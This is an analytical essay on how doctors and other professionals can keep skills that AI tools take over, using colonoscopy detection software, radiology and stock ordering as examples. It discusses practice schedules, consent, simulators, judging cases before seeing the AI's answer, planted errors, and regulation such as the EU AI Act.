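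A more important omission is that doctors also use their skill while the software is on, to notice growths it misses and decide which of its marks to believe. With no outages, the practising doctors average 32.5%, half a point below the full aided rate. If lost skill would lower the aided rate by more than half a point, practice is worthwhile even when the software never fails. In the earlier example of a doctor and software looking for 100 lesions, the joint result fell by a tenth as much as the doctor's own. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but at one-tenth, a six-point loss of skill would lower the aided rate by 0.6 points, just enough to justify the practice.

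The calculation also treats every adenoma as equally dangerous and assumes that 10% is enough practice. If 10% prevented only half of the drop, practice would be worthwhile only if the software were unavailable more than 14% of the time.

### Asking the patients

On these figures, in one of every 20 unaided examinations the doctor misses an adenoma that they would have found with the software on. Keeping the doctor in practice benefits only later patients, and only if the software fails. Teaching hospitals already ask patients to accept something similar when a supervised trainee treats them, but here the patient would be giving up a working tool that is already in the room.

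How much a hospital has to explain should depend on the strength of the evidence for the tool. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against detection software in 2025, so an unaided colonoscopy by a competent doctor is still ordinary care, and a clear notice with an easy way to refuse might be enough. A hospital that tells patients the software finds more growths should ask each of them for consent. No hospital should withhold a stroke-detection tool from an emergency patient so that doctors can practice, because that patient may be unable to consent and could suffer serious harm.

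Hospitals would also have to decide who gets the unaided examinations. If patients can refuse, the best informed probably will, leaving these examinations mostly to people who don't know they can refuse. Choosing low-risk patients would reduce the harm, but doctors would then practise mostly on people with few abnormalities to find.

Radiologists can avoid much of this problem by judging a scan on their own and then looking at the AI's result before sending the report, so the patient still benefits from both. This is harder in a colonoscopy, where the doctor has to find any growths while the camera is inside the patient. The software could perhaps delay its marks by a few seconds to give the doctor a chance to spot a growth first, though this would need testing.

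### Simulators and test cases

A simulator changes the break-even calculation because no patient has to go without the software, so the 5(1 − x) lost detections disappear and the main burden is staff time. Watching 100 ten-minute recordings of colonoscopies a year and marking the growths would take a doctor about 17 hours. If this preserved skill as well as real examinations do, it would be worth considering even for software that rarely fails. Recordings exercise only the ability to spot growths, but that is the task detection software takes over.

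In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points to the simulator tests that pilots take every six months. He suggests that AI tools could test the doctors who use them. Airline simulators are expensive, but hospitals can reuse old scans with known outcomes at little cost. In Britain, people who read breast-screening images already judge sets of difficult test cases under a scheme called PERFORMS.

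To practice working without the automated system, a planner could set orders from last year's sales figures, and a loan officer could assess old applications that the lender approved. These exercises should also withhold some of the data, since the companies hit by cyberattacks in 2025 lost both their systems and their data.

Simulator practice can be too predictable to help much, as the Boeing and Air France pilots' training seems to have been. Instructors would need to vary the failures and not announce them in advance.

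### Learning the work before getting the system

Beginners need a different kind of protection because they have no skill to maintain yet. An employer can require them to do a set number of cases unaided, or pass a test, before they get access to the AI. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 *JAMA* article by Keren, Desai and West that lists a minimum number of unaided cases and staged access as possible measures. The trade site DistilINFO reports that Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to perform a task without AI before using a tool for it.

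Some radiology training schemes already make trainees pass an assessment before they can provisionally authorise reports outside normal hours, according to *Radiology AI training and assessment*. AI that detects strokes and brain haemorrhages makes it harder for trainees to prepare, because they may see too few scans that it hasn't already marked. They still need the skill because the software makes mistakes. In a British study the paper cites, AI had a 9% error rate at detecting abnormalities on scans of stroke patients' blood vessels. But the paper suggests that AI could also act as a second reader and let trainees start this work earlier, which would give them more experience of urgent cases.

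No trial has compared trainees who had to wait for AI with trainees who had it from the start. The six Polish doctors in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues showed no sign of harm from early access, but six is far too few to settle the question. The best argument for waiting comes from the old typewriting experiments, which suggest that a doctor who once learned to read scans alone would be easier to retrain than one who never did.

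A test is a better condition for access to an automated system than a number of cases. A trainee who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients could easily have a true detection rate of 20% or 36%, and a hospital that only required 100 cases wouldn't know which. Either condition protects trainees' skill only until they get access, after which they can lose it like anyone else.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

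People can also get practice on every case if they have to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Goel and colleagues report that junior staff at Shell must define the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before using AI to refine it. They see early signs that staff ask better questions and progress faster towards independent work, but give no measurements.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes a similar exercise for trainee surgeons, the "AI-Off" test. Trainees assess a case alone, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Teachers would grade the explanation, so a trainee who disagreed with the AI for good reasons could do better than one who agreed without understanding. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues argue that junior doctors develop judgement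 through awkward and sometimes wrong first attempts. They argue that doctors who always start from an AI's answer may become good at editing but not at reasoning.

Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with 199 Americans recruited online. Participants had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, after a wait, or after clicking to ask for it.

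When the AI was wrong, 27% of answers in the cognitive-forcing groups identified the right ingredient to replace, compared with 8% in the groups that saw explanations immediately. The share of answers that followed the AI's mistake was also lower, at 48% compared with 64%. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over having them wait briefly.

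Participants found the forcing designs more complex. With these designs, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought got the whole decision right, including the choice of replacement, 11% of the time, up from 2%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An employer that relies on these designs may therefore give the most help to people who already like to think things through.

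Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without AI got 33.0% right, people who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 48.8%, and people who had the chance to answer alone first got 66.7%. The last group consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as the second, which probably explains much of its advantage. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment did not test whether people would resist bad advice.

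Thinking first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who worked alone before getting a language model wrote the best essays when they had enough time. Under time pressure, those who had the model from the start did best. A busy emergency department might therefore get little benefit from having staff think first. A breast-screening service would lose much of the time AI saves if radiologists had to read every scan alone first. It could instead require this for a random tenth of scans.

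The way a system presents its answer can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used a language model. But when the advice came with a supporting citation, the share of wrong recommendations they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. A hospital that makes doctors judge first could still lose the benefit if the software then shows them a persuasive citation for a wrong answer.

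None of these experiments tested whether people kept a skill. The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), in which people worked first with AI and then alone. Those who most often explained their reasoning to the AI did better alone than people who never had access to it. However, they chose to explain themselves, so they may already have been better at the task.

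### Planted errors

An employer can mix known mistakes into a system's output and record who catches them. Software tests airport security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Goel and colleagues describe companies that use such drills in training, with invented facts and unexpected answers from the AI.

Suppose someone checks 200 cases a day and 5% contain a planted error. That makes ten planted errors a day, or 400 in about two working months. If the person catches 80% of them, the standard error is two percentage points, so the employer would notice a fall to 70%. If the employer relied on real errors alone, they might be so rare that the same fall would stay hidden for years.

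The bonuses that Yin and colleagues propose might keep checkers attentive, but they may do less for people's ability to work out an answer themselves. A planner can learn to spot that an order for 1,590 kettles is wrong without being able to work out that the shop needs 159.

Some errors are also safer to plant than others. Adding a false mark to a scan wastes a little of a radiologist's time, but hiding a correct mark could leave a patient's cancer undetected. Hospitals can avoid that risk by inserting old scans on which the AI missed a cancer, and removing them before anyone writes to a patient. For colonoscopy, they would have to use recordings.

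### Sending people work for practice

Automated systems often leave people only the exceptions, which may be too few or too difficult to keep them in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that a system should sometimes give people tasks it would otherwise do itself, purely to maintain their skill. The system would also track what junior staff can do and send them work slightly beyond their current ability, with help that it gradually withdraws. People would explain their decisions in detail or describe in advance how a plan might fail.

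Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, don't test any of this. They accept that it would make work somewhat less efficient, and they warn that people asked to check too many things will start approving them without really checking. They suggest saving the extra effort for important or uncertain cases.

Keeping planners in practice at ordering stock could take little time. Each week, a company could choose 20 products, including a new one, a few best-sellers and some with faulty data, and ask a planner to set the orders before seeing the system's. At three minutes each, this would take an hour. The company could still place whichever order it trusted more, and the planner would learn from the sales figures which order had been closer. Lenders could do the same with loan applications, though loan officers would wait much longer to learn which decision had been right.

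The system would need a reliable measure of each person's skill to choose suitable tasks. It would also need someone to protect the practice hours, because a manager who plans to leave in three years has a strong incentive to remove a feature that deliberately slows the work down.

### What the rules require

Pilots have the most detailed rules for maintaining their skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a 2013 safety alert that continuous use of automatic flight systems does not reinforce pilots' skill in flying by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights in suitable conditions, and repeated and extended this advice in 2022 guidance. The advice is voluntary, but since 2019 airline pilots have had to train in a simulator for several emergencies, including a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. To fly for an American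 airline, a pilot must also have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the aircraft or an approved simulator.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to practise without the system. A bank could send its loan officers on a course and argue that it had complied, even if they had not assessed an application unaided for five years. A regulator might reply that such people are no longer competent, but the Act sets no test of unaided skill to settle the argument.

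These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review. The listed uses include scoring a person's creditworthiness, but not ordinary stock ordering or judging whether a company can repay a loan.

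Medical organisations have mostly issued warnings. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, made AI diagnosis its top concern for 2026 and said AI should not replace clinical judgement, according to AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). The head of the American council that accredits doctors' continuing education warned that fluent AI answers can erode expertise if doctors accept them uncritically, according to ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026). Christensen's *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (2026) describes similar fears at the Danish Council on Ethics.

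*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, goes further and suggests certifying surgeons to use particular AI tools, with training on how each tool fails. A surgeon who harmed a patient while using a tool without being certified, and without telling the patient so, might then have breached the duty of informed consent. Certification would test whether surgeons understand the AI, not whether they can manage without it. None of these organisations licenses doctors, so none can oblige a hospital to provide unaided practice.

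### Choosing which skills to keep

In Tanner's article, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills doctors need to retain. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions, including weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk, however accurate AI becomes. This is a good starting point, but a doctor can be accountable for a decision without being able to make it well, just as the Finnish accountants were accountable for tax reports they could not prepare well.

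A more practical rule is to keep a skill in practice if at least one of these is true, and if the harm it would probably prevent is worth more than the practice costs:

- The work can't wait until the system comes back or somebody relearns the skill.
- People need the skill to catch serious errors that nothing else would catch.
- People use it to find out things that the system doesn't know.

Reading emergency scans meets the first condition, and probably the second. Talking to loan applicants and knowing which suppliers exaggerate what they can deliver both meet the third. Rebalancing a portfolio meets none for most investors. Even when a skill qualifies, an employer needs only enough practised people to cover an outage and judge whether the system is still working well, plus a few more in case some leave.

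The employer then has to measure the skill with the system off, because results with the system on can be misleading. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31, 97 people). In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but showed no advantage in an exam without it.

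Fan recommends that such before-and-after tests include a delay and some unfamiliar problems. Employers should separately test how well people check the system's answers, by showing them wrong ones.

Suppose that every six months, 20 radiologists each read 100 old scans without AI and judge about 80% correctly. One radiologist's score has to fall by more than about 11 points between two tests before chance is an unlikely explanation. The average for all 20 only has to fall by about three points, or somewhat more if their true skills change by different amounts. A hospital could therefore use the average to decide whether the whole group needs more practice, but it should retest an individual radiologist before concluding that her skills have declined.
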